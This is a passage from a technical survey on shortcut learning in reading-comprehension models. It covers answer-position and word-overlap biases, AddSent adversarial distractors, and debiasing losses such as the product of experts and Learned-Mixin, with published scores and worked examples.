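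Researchers don't always mean the same thing by these labels. Sugawara and colleagues define overlap as the number of words the question shares with a sentence, while Mikula and colleagues count the words it shares with the whole passage. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) uses "shared words" for the assumption that the answer itself contains words from the question. A method that reduces overlap in one of these senses may not reduce it in the others.

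### Answer position

Ko and colleagues tested how badly the position of answers in training data can mislead a model. They trained BERT only on the SQuAD examples with answers in the first sentence of the passage and tested it on the ordinary development set. It scored 37.5 F1, while BERT trained on the same number of randomly chosen examples scored 85.1. The biased model scored 85.8 when the answer was in the first sentence, but 12.1 when it was elsewhere.

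Two changes to the training passages each recovered most of the loss. F1 on the full development passages rose to 81.2 when Ko and colleagues cut every training passage after its first sentence, and to 81.9 when they kept the passages whole but shuffled the sentences. The questions and answers were the same in all three cases, so they can't explain the low score. The model had learned to ignore the later part of a passage because it was trained on thousands of later sentences that never contained an answer.

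Other positions and datasets gave similar results. BERT scored 43.1 after training only on examples with answers in the second sentence, and 66.7 after training on examples with answers in the fifth sentence or later. On NewsQA, training on 17,000 examples with first-sentence answers gave a score of 28.0, compared with 56.2 for the same number of examples with later answers.

Ordinary SQuAD does not have this effect. BERT trained on all of it scored 88.7 on questions whose answers are in the first sentence and 88.6 on the rest. A third of the answers are in the first sentence, but the other two thirds seem to provide enough counterexamples to prevent the shortcut. A method that removes position bias therefore has little to correct in BERT trained on ordinary SQuAD, however well it works on the artificial training set.

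### How common the biases are

In *Improving QA Generalization by Concurrent Modeling of Multiple Biases*, Wu, Moosavi and colleagues compared five datasets using four bias models:

- The question-word model sees the passage but only the question word, such as "when".
- The no-question model sees only the passage.
- The similar-sentence model sees the whole question but only the passage sentence most similar to it. It stands for lexical overlap.
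- The shallow model is a reduced version of BiDAF, meant to catch simple patterns that the others miss.

Each model was trained on half of the examples and tested on the other half. The table gives the percentage of examples each model answered correctly.

| Dataset | Question word | No question | Similar sentence | Shallow | At least one | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 17.9 | 8.8 | 51.9 | 32.7 | 61.9 | 3.4 |
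| HotpotQA | 26.8 | 18.2 | 56.5 | 45.1 | 74.5 | 6.9 |
| TriviaQA | 29.6 | 26.8 | 41.6 | 21.3 | 58.1 | 6.2 |
| NewsQA | 16.2 | 7.9 | 11.4 | 17.4 | 31.8 | 1.0 |
| Natural Questions | 47.5 | 38.5 | 51.0 | 38.7 | 64.8 | 23.2 |

In SQuAD, 61.9% of examples can be solved by at least one of the four bias models, but only 3.4% can be solved by all four. The figures are 31.8% and 1.0% for NewsQA, and 64.8% and 23.2% for Natural Questions. Most biased examples in SQuAD and NewsQA can therefore be solved with some shortcuts but not others, whereas almost a quarter of all examples in Natural Questions can be solved with any of the four.

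The similar-sentence model sees the full question and a full sentence, so its answers may well come from reading comprehension, and its 61.9% on SQuAD doesn't measure how many questions require no reading. Sugawara and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a single sentence is enough to answer 92% of SQuAD's answerable questions. Wu and colleagues chose the sentence with Sentence-BERT, a model that compares meanings and can match a paraphrase that shares few words with the question. The first two columns are better evidence of shortcuts, because those bias models aren't given the question's topic.

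Natural Questions is the most biased of the five by that measure, which is surprising because its questions come from people who had not seen the passage. This is probably because its MRQA passages are only the parts of pages that hold the answers. An answer tends to stand out in a passage that was selected for containing it. Writing questions without seeing the passage reduces how many of its words they reuse, but doesn't prevent the answer from standing out.

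The table also gives a rough idea of which shortcuts would remain if a model stopped using overlap. In SQuAD, the other three bias models solve a further 10.0% of examples that the similar-sentence model does not (61.9 − 51.9). In NewsQA they solve a further 20.4%, almost two thirds of all the examples that any bias model solves there. In Natural Questions, the question word alone is enough to solve 47.5% of examples. A model that stopped using overlap, SQuAD's strongest bias, could therefore still use the biases that matter most in NewsQA and the question word in Natural Questions.

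Test datasets also vary in how much they reward a shortcut. Wu and colleagues trained bias models on Natural Questions and tested them on unseen datasets. The similar-sentence model scored 57.6 EM on RelationExtraction but only 14.6 on DROP. A model that stops using an overlap shortcut could therefore lose points on RelationExtraction but very few on DROP, even if its reading improved equally on both.

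### Why training picks up shortcuts

SQuAD also contains many questions that shortcuts don't solve, and a model could use those to learn to read. To find out why it often learns the shortcut instead, Lai and colleagues made pairs of SQuAD examples that differ only in whether a shortcut works. For the question "When did Luther graduate?", the hard version of the passage says that he entered university in 1501 and received his master's degree in 1506. The easy version leaves out the sentence with 1501, so "when" is enough to find the answer. They also reworded the questions by translating them into German, then Chinese, then back into English. They kept a question only if at most a quarter of its content words appeared in the answer sentence, so that matching words would be of little use.

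They then trained models on about 6,300 examples, varying the share of easy versions from 0% to 90%. BiDAF scored 69 F1 on hard test questions when trained only on hard versions, and 55 when 90% were easy. Its scores on easy test questions stayed fairly steady. BERT followed the same trend. On the Luther question, BiDAF trained on hard versions selected 1506, but once more than 70% of the training examples were easy, it identified only that the answer should be a date. However, a training set with 90% easy versions contains only about 630 hard ones, so part of the drop may come from having too few hard examples. The experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of the shortcut.

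Shortcuts also take less training to learn. BERT reached 90 F1 on the easy versions of its training questions after 250 steps, compared with 350 for the hard versions. Lai and colleagues simulated smaller models by blocking some of the numbers in each word's vector before BERT used it to mark the answer. With 96 numbers left, BERT could still reach 91 F1 on the easy versions, but it needed 384 for the hard ones.

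When a model trained on both easy and hard versions, its score on easy test questions rose first. When easy versions made up 10% of the training data, BiDAF's gap between easy and hard test questions peaked at 27 points, then narrowed to 24 as its score on hard questions passed 60. When they made up 90%, its score on easy questions reached about 85 within 300 steps, but its score on hard questions hardly changed over the next 800 steps.

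The training objective may explain this. Each example adds −ln p to the loss, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct start or end. In an invented example, a shortcut gives p = 0.95 on easy questions and p = 0.3 on hard ones, so an easy question adds 0.05 and a hard one adds 1.20. If 90% of the questions are hard, they contribute 0.9 × 1.20 = 1.08 to the average loss, and a model can remove most of that by learning to recognise paraphrases. If only 10% are hard, they contribute 0.12, so learning the same skill lowers the loss by a ninth as much. Lai and colleagues offer a similar explanation, but only as a guess.

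### Which shortcuts models learn first

Many examples allow several shortcuts at once. In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) trained BERT and RoBERTa on examples that any of three shortcuts could solve: looking in the first sentence, looking in the sentence with the longest run of words from the question, and picking the only name or date of the right type. They then tested the models on examples where only one of the three worked. On both SQuAD and Natural Questions, the models scored highest where the first-sentence shortcut worked, and they reached much of that score within the first few hundred training steps. The models also scored better where word or type matching worked than where none of the three did, so they had learned a mixture of shortcuts.

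To measure how easy each shortcut is to learn, Shinoda and colleagues built training sets that only one shortcut could solve and calculated a description length for each:

L = Σₙ −log₂ p(yₙ | xₙ)

Here xₙ is a question with its passage and yₙ is the correct answer. They fed the data to the model in portions and computed each example's probability with a model trained only on earlier portions. If a shortcut is easy to learn, the model soon predicts new answers well and L is small. For BERT on Natural Questions, L was 6,280 bits for position, 12,240 for word matching and 11,760 for type matching. On SQuAD, the order depended on the model. Position was again easiest for BERT, at 4,650 bits against 4,940 for word matching, but word matching was easier than position for RoBERTa.

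The shortcut that models preferred was also the easiest to prevent. Shinoda and colleagues trained BERT on 5,000 SQuAD examples and varied the share that were counterexamples to a shortcut. For the position shortcut, BERT scored equally on counterexamples and on examples that fit the shortcut when 70% of the training examples were counterexamples. This agrees well with Ko and colleagues' result for ordinary SQuAD, where 68% of answers are outside the first sentence and BERT shows no position gap. Too many counterexamples can also do harm, since scores on first-sentence answers fell beyond 70%.

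For word matching and type matching, almost no mixture made the scores equal. Shinoda and colleagues conclude that adding counterexamples is not enough for these shortcuts and that the training method may have to change. But equal scores may be the wrong target, because a counterexample to type matching contains at least two names or dates that could be the answer, which makes it harder for a careful reader too. Some of the remaining gap may reflect this difficulty.

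Newer language models also learn shortcuts, although the evidence comes mostly from other tasks. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), models trained to write out their reasoning saw a planted signal that agreed with the answer during training but not at test time, when they frequently gave the signal as their answer. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, describes models that do arithmetic as if the order of operations did not matter, and fail when the premises come in a random order. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) found that word overlap still affects how large language models represent text throughout their depth, even in models trained to compare meanings. This does not prove that such a model would choose the wrong answer in a passage.

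### When a useful cue becomes a shortcut

Matching words is also an ordinary part of reading. Someone looking for the dates of St. Kazimierz Church should go to the sentence that mentions it. When Weissenborn and colleagues gave a simple neural network one extra number for each passage word, 1 if the word was in the question and 0 if not, its F1 on SQuAD rose from 58.2 to 71.8. They think this works because the network has information about the question as it processes the passage.

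Sugawara and colleagues also judged the minimum skill needed to answer a sample of SQuAD questions. They divided the dataset into a harder part, which their two simple heuristics could not solve, and an easier part with the remaining 84% of questions, then examined 30 questions from each. Among the valid questions, 59% in the easier part needed only word matching, provided that the reader knew what type of answer to look for, compared with 22% in the harder part. The samples are small, but they suggest that word matching is a legitimate way to answer a large share of SQuAD.

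The cue becomes a shortcut when a model follows it even though the rest of the question points to a different answer. Weissenborn and colleagues asked their full system, FastQA, "What religion did the Yuan discourage, to support Buddhism?" It answered "Tibetan", which stands directly before "Buddhism" in the passage. The correct answer, Taoism, comes later in the sentence, and a model must take "discourage" into account to find it. Choosing a phrase of the right type near the question's words accounted for 44 of the 50 correct answers they examined, but also 35 of the 55 errors.

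Mikula and colleagues' definition still counts overlap as a bias, because some valid examples contradict it. But the same is true of almost any single feature of a text, so the definition doesn't establish whether a particular model relies on overlap too much. A better test is whether the model changes its answer when overlap and the other evidence point to different answers. In the paragraph about Super Bowl quarterbacks, overlap can reasonably draw a model's attention to the sentence about Jeff Dean. A model that reads properly then rejects that sentence because it is about a different game.

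Debiasing should remove only the part of a performance gap that humans don't also show. Mikula and colleagues compared SQuAD's annotators with each other and found that they, too, did considerably worse on long answers, probably because it is harder to decide where a long answer begins and ends. Most models showed about the same gap, so much of their apparent reliance on answer length may reflect the difficulty of long answers.

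*BenchMarker* (2026) makes a related distinction between two ways a model can answer a multiple-choice question from the options alone. Suppose the options are a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model may pick the can because it is the only drink, which is a shortcut. Or it may notice that the other three don't degrade, infer that the question is about recycling, and pick the can. To tell the two apart, *BenchMarker* asks the model to guess the missing question and has another language model compare the guess with the original.

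Position is much easier to classify as a bias than word overlap, because being in the first sentence is no evidence that a phrase answers a particular question. A debiasing method can discourage a model from using position without removing anything it needs to answer questions. But if the method reduces the influence of every example that overlap solves, it also weakens training on questions where matching words is the right approach, and an unseen dataset may contain many such questions.

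## Training on adversarial distractor sentences

In 2017, Jia and Liang added misleading sentences to a model's training passages to reduce its reliance on word overlap. The model recovered most of its lost score on the test it had trained for, but a small change to the test removed nearly all of the gain.

### How AddSent builds a distractor

A distractor is a sentence that resembles the question but does not answer it. Jia and Liang call their main procedure for making distractors AddSent. One of their examples is a SQuAD paragraph about Nikola Tesla, whose uncles paid for him to leave Gospić for Prague in January 1880. The question is "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" and the answer is "Prague". AddSent then takes five steps:

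1. A program alters the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. "Tesla" becomes "Tadakatsu" and "1880" becomes "1881", which gives "What city did Tadakatsu move to in 1881?"
2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one. It has a fixed list of 26 types with one fake answer each, so "Prague" becomes "Chicago", and the fake answer for a person is always "Jeff Dean".
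3. About 50 grammatical rules combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement.
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the statement, and three others discard versions that are ungrammatical or contradict the true answer. One result is "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881."
5. AddSent adds each remaining version to the end of the paragraph in turn, runs the model, and keeps the version that produces the worst answer.

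The answer is still "Prague", because a sentence about Tadakatsu is no evidence about Tesla.

AddOneSent uses the same sentences but picks one at random in the last step. It never queries the model, so every model gets the same distractor, and the test is easier.

Jia and Liang ran both tests on sixteen published models, using 1,000 questions from SQuAD's development set. The models' average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4 on AddSent and to 46.6 on AddOneSent. ReasoNet, the best of the sixteen on ordinary SQuAD, fell from 81.1 to 39.4 on AddSent. Human F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5 on AddSent, but only to 89.2 on AddOneSent. Most of the human loss on AddSent occurs because the test counts the worst of up to five attempts, and people make occasional mistakes anyway.

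Models and humans also made different kinds of errors. Jia and Liang looked at questions that four of the models had answered correctly without the added sentence. When these models answered incorrectly on AddSent, their answers came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for humans.

A model can answer an AddSent question correctly without comparing Tesla with Tadakatsu, by using the word-matching shortcut that the test is meant to expose. Among the questions that the strongest version of BiDAF still got right, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong. The questions it got right were also shorter. Changing one word of a short question removes much of its overlap with the distractor, so the original sentence may still be the better match.

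### Retraining on distractors

Jia and Liang created distractors for training by running the first three steps on every SQuAD training example, leaving out the crowdworkers because of the cost. They trained one BiDAF model on the original and altered examples together, and another on the original examples alone. Their modified test, AddSentMod, puts the distractor at the start of the paragraph and uses different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". The table gives F1 scores.

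| Test | Trained on SQuAD | Trained on SQuAD and distractors |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Training on distractors raised the score by 35.6 points on AddSent and by 4.9 points on AddSentMod. A model that had learned to check whether a sentence is about the right person would do equally well on both.

Jia and Liang suspect that the model had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers. In the altered examples, the last sentence never contained the answer, and "Jeff Dean" was almost always wrong. A model could therefore lower its training loss without comparing the distractor with the question. Shinoda and colleagues later found that position is among the easiest patterns to learn. But the model can't have ignored every last sentence, because it still scored 75.1 on ordinary SQuAD, where the last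 sentence sometimes contains the answer. It probably combined position with other signs of a distractor.

### Varying the position and the fake answer

AddSentMod changes two things at once, so its low score doesn't show which change mattered. In *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, Wang and Bansal (2018) separated the effects of the two changes. They also proposed AddSentDiverse, which makes more varied training examples. It inserts the distractor at a random place in the paragraph and draws the fake answer from all SQuAD answers of the right type, instead of using one fake answer per type.

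They used a stronger version of BiDAF with pretrained word vectors and added enough distractors to make up 20% of the training data. The table gives the model's F1 on SQuAD and on four versions of AddSent.

| Training data | SQuAD | Distractor last | Distractor first | Random position | First, new fake answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| With AddSent | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
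| With AddSentDiverse | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

Moving the distractor from the end to the start lowered the score of the model trained with AddSent by 27.6 points, and changing the fake answers lowered it by another 5.1. The model had therefore mainly learned the distractor's position. When Wang and Bansal put every training distractor first instead, the pattern reversed, and the resulting model scored 79.8 when the test distractor came first and 60.2 when it came last.

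Random placement works because it keeps the true answer in almost the same position as in SQuAD, so the model can no longer use position to spot a distractor. The model trained with AddSentDiverse scored between 76.0 and 77.5 wherever the distractor appeared.

The model trained on AddSentDiverse lost about a point on ordinary SQuAD and still scored about 6.5 points lower on AddSent than on SQuAD. Wang and Bansal attribute part of this gap to the model's trouble telling opposites such as "domestic" and "foreign" apart. Word vectors are learned from the contexts in which words occur, and opposites occur in similar contexts. For each word in the question or passage, they gave the model two extra numbers showing whether a synonym or an opposite appears in the other text. With AddSentDiverse training, this raised the AddSent score from 77.0 to 78.9 and brought the SQuAD score back to 84.5. With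 ordinary training, it raised the AddSent score only from 42.5 to 44.6, because SQuAD contains few examples that would teach a model to use the extra numbers.

Nearly two thirds of the remaining errors on AddSent were on questions that the model also got wrong without a distractor. In another third, the model chose an answer from the distractor, mostly where AddSent had swapped a name or where the distractor was faulty and did answer the question.

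AddSentDiverse fixed the failure on AddSentMod, but every test used SQuAD paragraphs with at most one inserted sentence. These distractors were built in nearly the same way and all repeat most of the question with a few words changed, a pattern that a model could learn to recognise. Wang and Bansal hoped that their method would extend to other attacks that insert text, but they did not test it on another dataset. AddSent became a common test for later debiasing methods, and their results on it may not carry over to other datasets either.

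### Inoculation by fine-tuning

A low score on a counterexample set can have two causes. The training data may never have required the skill, or the model may be unable to learn it. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to tell these apart. They take a model trained on the original dataset, train it further on a small number of counterexamples, at most 1,000, and test it again on both sets. What happens to the two scores suggests the cause:

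- If the model now does well on both sets, the original training data lacked variety.
- If neither score changes, the weakness is in the model.
- If the score on the original set falls, the two sets contain patterns that conflict, and the cause is less clear.

The clearest examples come from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Adding the words "and true is true" to the second sentence lowers a model's accuracy. After training on only 100 such examples, one model regained more than 90% of the lost accuracy and still did well on the original test, so the original training data had caused the drop. By contrast, further training on misspelled words hardly helped.

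Results on a set that tests reasoning about numbers show that the method can mislead. One model closed the whole gap after training on 100 examples, but its score on the original dataset dropped substantially. The model is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from so few examples, and Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules about the phrases "more than" and "less than" give the right label for 82% of the set.

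After training on 400 of Jia and Liang's distractor examples, BiDAF closed more than 60% of the performance gap but lost 7% on ordinary SQuAD. QANet followed the same trend. Liu and colleagues say the likely reason is that the distractor was always at the end. Inoculation therefore can't show whether the dataset or the model is at fault if the counterexample set has a shortcut of its own. Wang and Bansal's more varied distractors closed most of the gap and lowered SQuAD performance by only about one point. This suggests that the main cause is SQuAD's lack of counterexamples, and that the model's difficulty with opposites is a smaller weakness.

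In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) repeated the training with newer models, using two sizes of ELECTRA and a mixture of 80% SQuAD and 20% AddSent examples. The 14-million-parameter model rose from 54.0 to 66.6 EM on AddSent but fell from 78.2 to 62.9 on SQuAD. The 110-million-parameter model improved on both, from 68.9 to 88.4 on AddSent and from 85.5 to 90.0 on SQuAD. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh conclude that a large enough model can improve on AddSent without losing accuracy on SQuAD.

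However, Jia and Liang built AddSent from 1,000 development questions, often making several versions of a question with different distractors, and Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh trained on 1,779 AddSent examples. Unless they kept all versions of a question in the same split, the model may have seen the answers to test questions during training. They also did not test the model on other adversarial sets, so the result doesn't show whether the larger ELECTRA would do well on AddSentMod.

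### Large language models on distractor tests

Large language models resist distractors better than earlier fine-tuned models, but they still lose many points. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023) tested both kinds of model on AddSentDiverse in *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?* With three solved examples in its input, GPT-3.5 fell from 89.6 to 68.0 F1. Seven models fine-tuned on SQuAD lost 38 to 58 points. BERT fell from 87.1 to 32.5, and the best of the seven, LUKE, fell from 95.2 to 57.5. These scores aren't comparable with those Talmor and Berant reported on Jia and Liang's own sentences. Chen and colleagues made their distractors with an automatic toolkit, and some may have been faulty.

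*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, tests them on Jia and Liang's original set. Models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters all did substantially worse on adversarial question answering than on SQuAD, and training them to follow instructions made little difference. They showed no such loss on a similar adversarial test of paraphrase detection. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) found that GPT-4 was also affected when a passage contained a second chain of evidence that only a minor detail ruled out.

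More recent tests use reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) compares distractors that a language model wrote for each question with irrelevant documents chosen at random. The table gives the models' scores on MuSiQue, a dataset of multi-step questions.

| Model | No distractor | Random document | Distractor written for the question |
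|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 82.0 | 73.7 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 70.0 | 68.0 | 16.2 |

Gemini-2.5-Pro scored highest without distractors but lost almost 50 points with them, while DeepSeek-R1 lost about 13. These models are from 2025, so newer ones may do better. The distractors may also be less fair than AddSent's, because Lee and colleagues filtered out those that helped a model to answer, whereas AddSent's crowdworkers removed sentences that contradicted the true answer. Some of the loss may therefore come from text that would also mislead a careful reader.

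Lee and colleagues also trained models on distractors, with mixed results. When they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on a dataset with many kinds of distractor, its average score on eleven tests with question-specific distractors fell from 24.6 to 16.7. The same training raised the average of a Llama-based model with 8 billion parameters from 6.3 to 14.7. Reinforcement learning worked better for Qwen3-4B, raising its average to 31.5 with a reward for correct answers and to 33.4 with an added reward for picking out the useful information. On MuSiQue alone, though, it scored 20.5 with the added reward and 22.4 without it. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) reports a clearer benefit from fine-tuning for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and finds that larger models generally cope better with irrelevant passages.

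A few hard distractors can cause most of the loss in accuracy. In *The First Drop of Ink* (2026), Llama-3.2-1B answered Natural Questions from about 8,000 tokens of text. Its accuracy was 68.5% when all the distractors were easy, 58.5% when 1% of them were hard, and 38.0% when 10% were. With half as much text, making 1% of the distractors hard lowered accuracy by only one point. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) used copies of the evidence sentence with only a number changed. Accuracy fell from 100% to 67% with one copy and to 33% with two, although each figure is based on just 15 trials. If the changed number was the answer, a human reader could not have picked the right sentence either.

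Ordinary changes to a passage do far less harm. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, replaced SQuAD paragraphs with later versions of the same Wikipedia text. Sixteen fine-tuned models lost at most 1% of the F1 they had scored on the original SQuAD. Wikipedia's editors have no reason to add a sentence that imitates a question. But search engines select text because it resembles the query, so the snippets in SearchQA and TriviaQA are likely to contain many near-matches to the question. These vary in form, and a model that has learned to spot a reworded question may not recognise them.

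## Training against one known bias

Researchers can also reduce a bias without adding anything to the training data. They use a bias model to find the examples that can be solved using the bias alone, and train the main model to learn less from them. At test time, they use only the main model.

In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) tested several versions of this procedure on Jia and Liang's misleading sentences. The versions differ in how they use the bias model's predictions in the main model's training objective. The most successful one raised F1 on AddSent by 9.3 points but lowered it on ordinary SQuAD by 4.7.

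### Building the bias model

For AddSent, Clark and colleagues built a bias model that could only match words. It scores each sentence of the passage by TF-IDF, which measures how many words the sentence shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. Every word in a sentence gets the same score, so the bias model can pick a sentence but not an answer within it.

A bias model can be even simpler. To remove position bias, Ko and colleagues calculated the share of training answers that fall in the first sentence of a passage, the second, and so on. Their bias model scores each word by the share for its sentence, without using the text of the question or the passage.

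Researchers apply each of the formulas below twice, once for the start of the answer and once for the end, and add the two losses. *Look to the Right* (2022) does this to counter a bias in where the answer appears relative to other words. It keeps the bias model fixed while training the main model.

### Reweighting and debiased focal loss

Let p be the probability that the main model gives to the correct word and b the probability that the bias model gives to it. Ordinary training minimises −log p. The simplest change is to multiply each example's loss by a weight that shrinks as b grows:

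reweighted loss = −(1 − b) log p

Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, proposed a more general version called debiased focal loss:

debiased focal loss = −(1 − b)^γ log p

The number γ controls how sharply the weight falls. Setting γ = 0 gives the ordinary loss, and γ = 1 gives reweighting. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used γ = 2 by default.

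### Product of experts

Another method multiplies the two models' probabilities for each word i of the passage and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

p̂ᵢ = pᵢbᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼbⱼ

The loss is then −log p̂ for the correct word. If the bias model already gives that word a high probability, the combined prediction is nearly right whatever the main model predicts, so training does little to teach the main model the same pattern. This method is a product of experts, which Clark and colleagues call the bias product.

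They justify it with Bayes' rule. They divide an example into its biased features and everything else, and assume the two are independent once the answer is known. Leaving aside how common each answer is, the probability of an answer given the whole example is then proportional to the product of its probability given the biased features and its probability given everything else. The bias model supplies the first factor, so the main model should learn the second.

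### A worked example

In an invented case, the main model has to choose between two words. The bias model gives the correct word a probability of 0.9 in one training example and 0.1 in another. The table shows how strongly each example pushes up the main model's score for the correct word, measured by the gradient of the loss. This push is 1 − p for ordinary training, (1 − p) times the weight for reweighting and focal loss, and 1 − p̂ for the product of experts.

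| Method | b = 0.9, p = 0.5 | b = 0.1, p = 0.5 | b = 0.9, p = 0.9 | b = 0.1, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reweighting | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.005 | 0.405 | 0.001 | 0.081 |
| Product of experts | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.012 | 0.5 |

Under debiased focal loss, the example that the bias model gets wrong always trains the main model 81 times as strongly as the one it gets right. Under the product of experts, the ratio is 9 when the main model is undecided and 41 when it gives the correct word a probability of 0.9.

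The last column shows a side effect of multiplying the two models' predictions. The main model already gives the correct word a probability of 0.9, but the bias model gives the other word 0.9, so the combined probability of the correct word is only 0.5 and training still makes large updates to the main model. The main model's probability has to reach almost 0.99 before the combined probability reaches 0.9. The main model therefore learns to compensate for a bias model that will be absent at test time.

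Training against a known bias can leave a model biased in the opposite direction. Clark and colleagues added two words to natural language inference examples. The first usually indicated the correct label, and the second showed whether the first was reliable. When the second word marked the first as random, a model trained with the product gave the label indicated by the first word an average probability of 22.5%, compared with the 33% a neutral model would give with three labels. The main model had learned to subtract the bias model's prediction because the second word broke the assumption of independence.

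### Learned-Mixin and its entropy penalty

Clark and colleagues' remedy, Learned-Mixin, lets the main model decide for each example how much the bias model should count:

p̂ᵢ ∝ pᵢ · bᵢ^g(x)

Here g(x) is a number that the main model computes from its internal vectors for the example x. It can't be negative, which prevents the model from reversing the bias. Suppose the bias model gives two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. With g = 1 these stay the same, and Learned-Mixin is identical to the product of experts. With g = 5 they become 0.88 and 0.12, and with g = 0 they become equal, so the bias model has no effect. On the planted words, Learned-Mixin raised the 22.5% to 34.5%.

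However, the main model can also set g close to 0 everywhere and learn the bias itself, as in ordinary training. To discourage this, Clark and colleagues added an entropy penalty to the loss:

R = w · H(softmax(g(x) log b))

H is the entropy, −Σ z log z, which is highest when all the words have equal probability. The penalty is therefore smallest when g is large and the bias model has a clear influence. The researcher must choose w, which sets the penalty's strength. On AddSent, g averaged 0.13 without the penalty and 5.16 with it.

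### Confidence regularisation

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, wanted the main model to keep learning from biased examples, but with less confidence. They first train a teacher, a copy of the main model, in the ordinary way. They then flatten the teacher's probabilities tᵢ by an amount that depends on β, the probability that the bias model gives to the correct answer:

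sᵢ = tᵢ^(1−β) / Σⱼ tⱼ^(1−β)

The main model learns to reproduce these flattened probabilities, with the loss −Σ sᵢ log pᵢ. If the teacher gives the correct one of two answers 0.95, the target is 0.93 when β = 0.1 and 0.57 when β = 0.9. The correct answer stays ahead either way. The method has no γ or w to choose, but *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) points out that it can't run in a single stage because the teacher must be trained first.

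Utama and colleagues tested the method on natural language inference, fact checking and paraphrase detection, but not on question answering. It raised BERT's accuracy on HANS, a natural language inference test set with counterexamples to the word-overlap bias, from 61.1% to 69.1%, while in-domain accuracy stayed at 84.3%.

The method did not transfer well to question answering. When *Improving QA Generalization by Concurrent Modeling of Multiple Biases* applied it to lexical overlap in Natural Questions, the in-domain score fell by 5.3 EM and the score on unseen datasets rose by only 0.3. One possible reason is that inference has three labels, while an extractive model chooses among all the words in a passage. Suppose a teacher gives the correct word a probability of 0.95 and spreads the rest evenly over the other 136 words of a typical SQuAD passage. With β = 0.9, the target for the correct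 word falls to 0.016. A real teacher would give most words far less than an even share, so the effect would be milder, but the target could still contain very little information about where the answer is.

### Clark and colleagues' results on adversarial SQuAD

Clark and colleagues trained the main model, an updated BiDAF, without any misleading sentences. The table gives F1 scores. For these results, they excluded pronouns and numbers from the TF-IDF scores.

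| Training method | AddSent | AddOneSent | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.5 | 53.9 | 80.6 |
| Reweighting | 41.6 | 53.1 | 80.6 |
| Product of experts | 47.2 | 57.7 | 78.6 |
| Learned-Mixin | 42.3 | 53.5 | 80.4 |
| Learned-Mixin with entropy penalty | 51.8 | 60.7 | 75.9 |

Only two of the methods helped, and both lowered the score on ordinary SQuAD. Clark and colleagues expected this trade-off because matching words helps on SQuAD. Even the best AddSent score is well below the 77 to 80 that Wang and Bansal reached with a similar model by training on distractors like those in the test.

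Reweighting probably failed because the bias model splits each sentence's probability evenly among its words. Even if a 25-word sentence gets all the probability, each word gets only 1/25 = 0.04. The example then keeps 96% of its weight, so training hardly changes. The product of experts can still use this weak signal because it compares the sentences with one another.

Clark and colleagues added the filter on pronouns and numbers because AddSent's distractors never contain a pronoun or number from the question. Without the filter, the full method gained 5.8 points on AddSent instead of 9.3 and lost 6.5 on SQuAD instead of 4.7. Part of the improvement on AddSent therefore came from knowing how Jia and Liang had built the test.

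Clark and colleagues also used knowledge of the test to choose w, the strength of the penalty. They had no separate data that differed from the training set in a similar way, so they chose w by the score on the test set, which they acknowledge as an important caveat. The best value was 2.0 for adversarial SQuAD but between 0.005 and 0.4 in their other experiments, so it would have been hard to guess. The product of experts without the filter relied least on knowledge of the test. It gained 1.9 points on AddSent and lost 2.4 on SQuAD.

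### Held-out question types and answer positions

Clark and colleagues also made a harder split of TriviaQA, called TriviaQA-CP. They removed all questions about locations from the training data and tested on those questions, then did the same with questions about people. A model trained without location questions can learn that place names are rarely the answer. The bias model's only input was whether each word belonged to the name of a person, place or organisation.

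Learned-Mixin with the entropy penalty raised EM from 41.2 to 47.8 on the location questions and from 39.7 to 44.4 on the questions about people. Scores on TriviaQA's ordinary development questions fell slightly, by 1.5 and 0.4 points. Here too, Clark and colleagues chose w on the test set. The test has new types of question, but the passages and the question writers are still TriviaQA's, so it isn't an unseen dataset.

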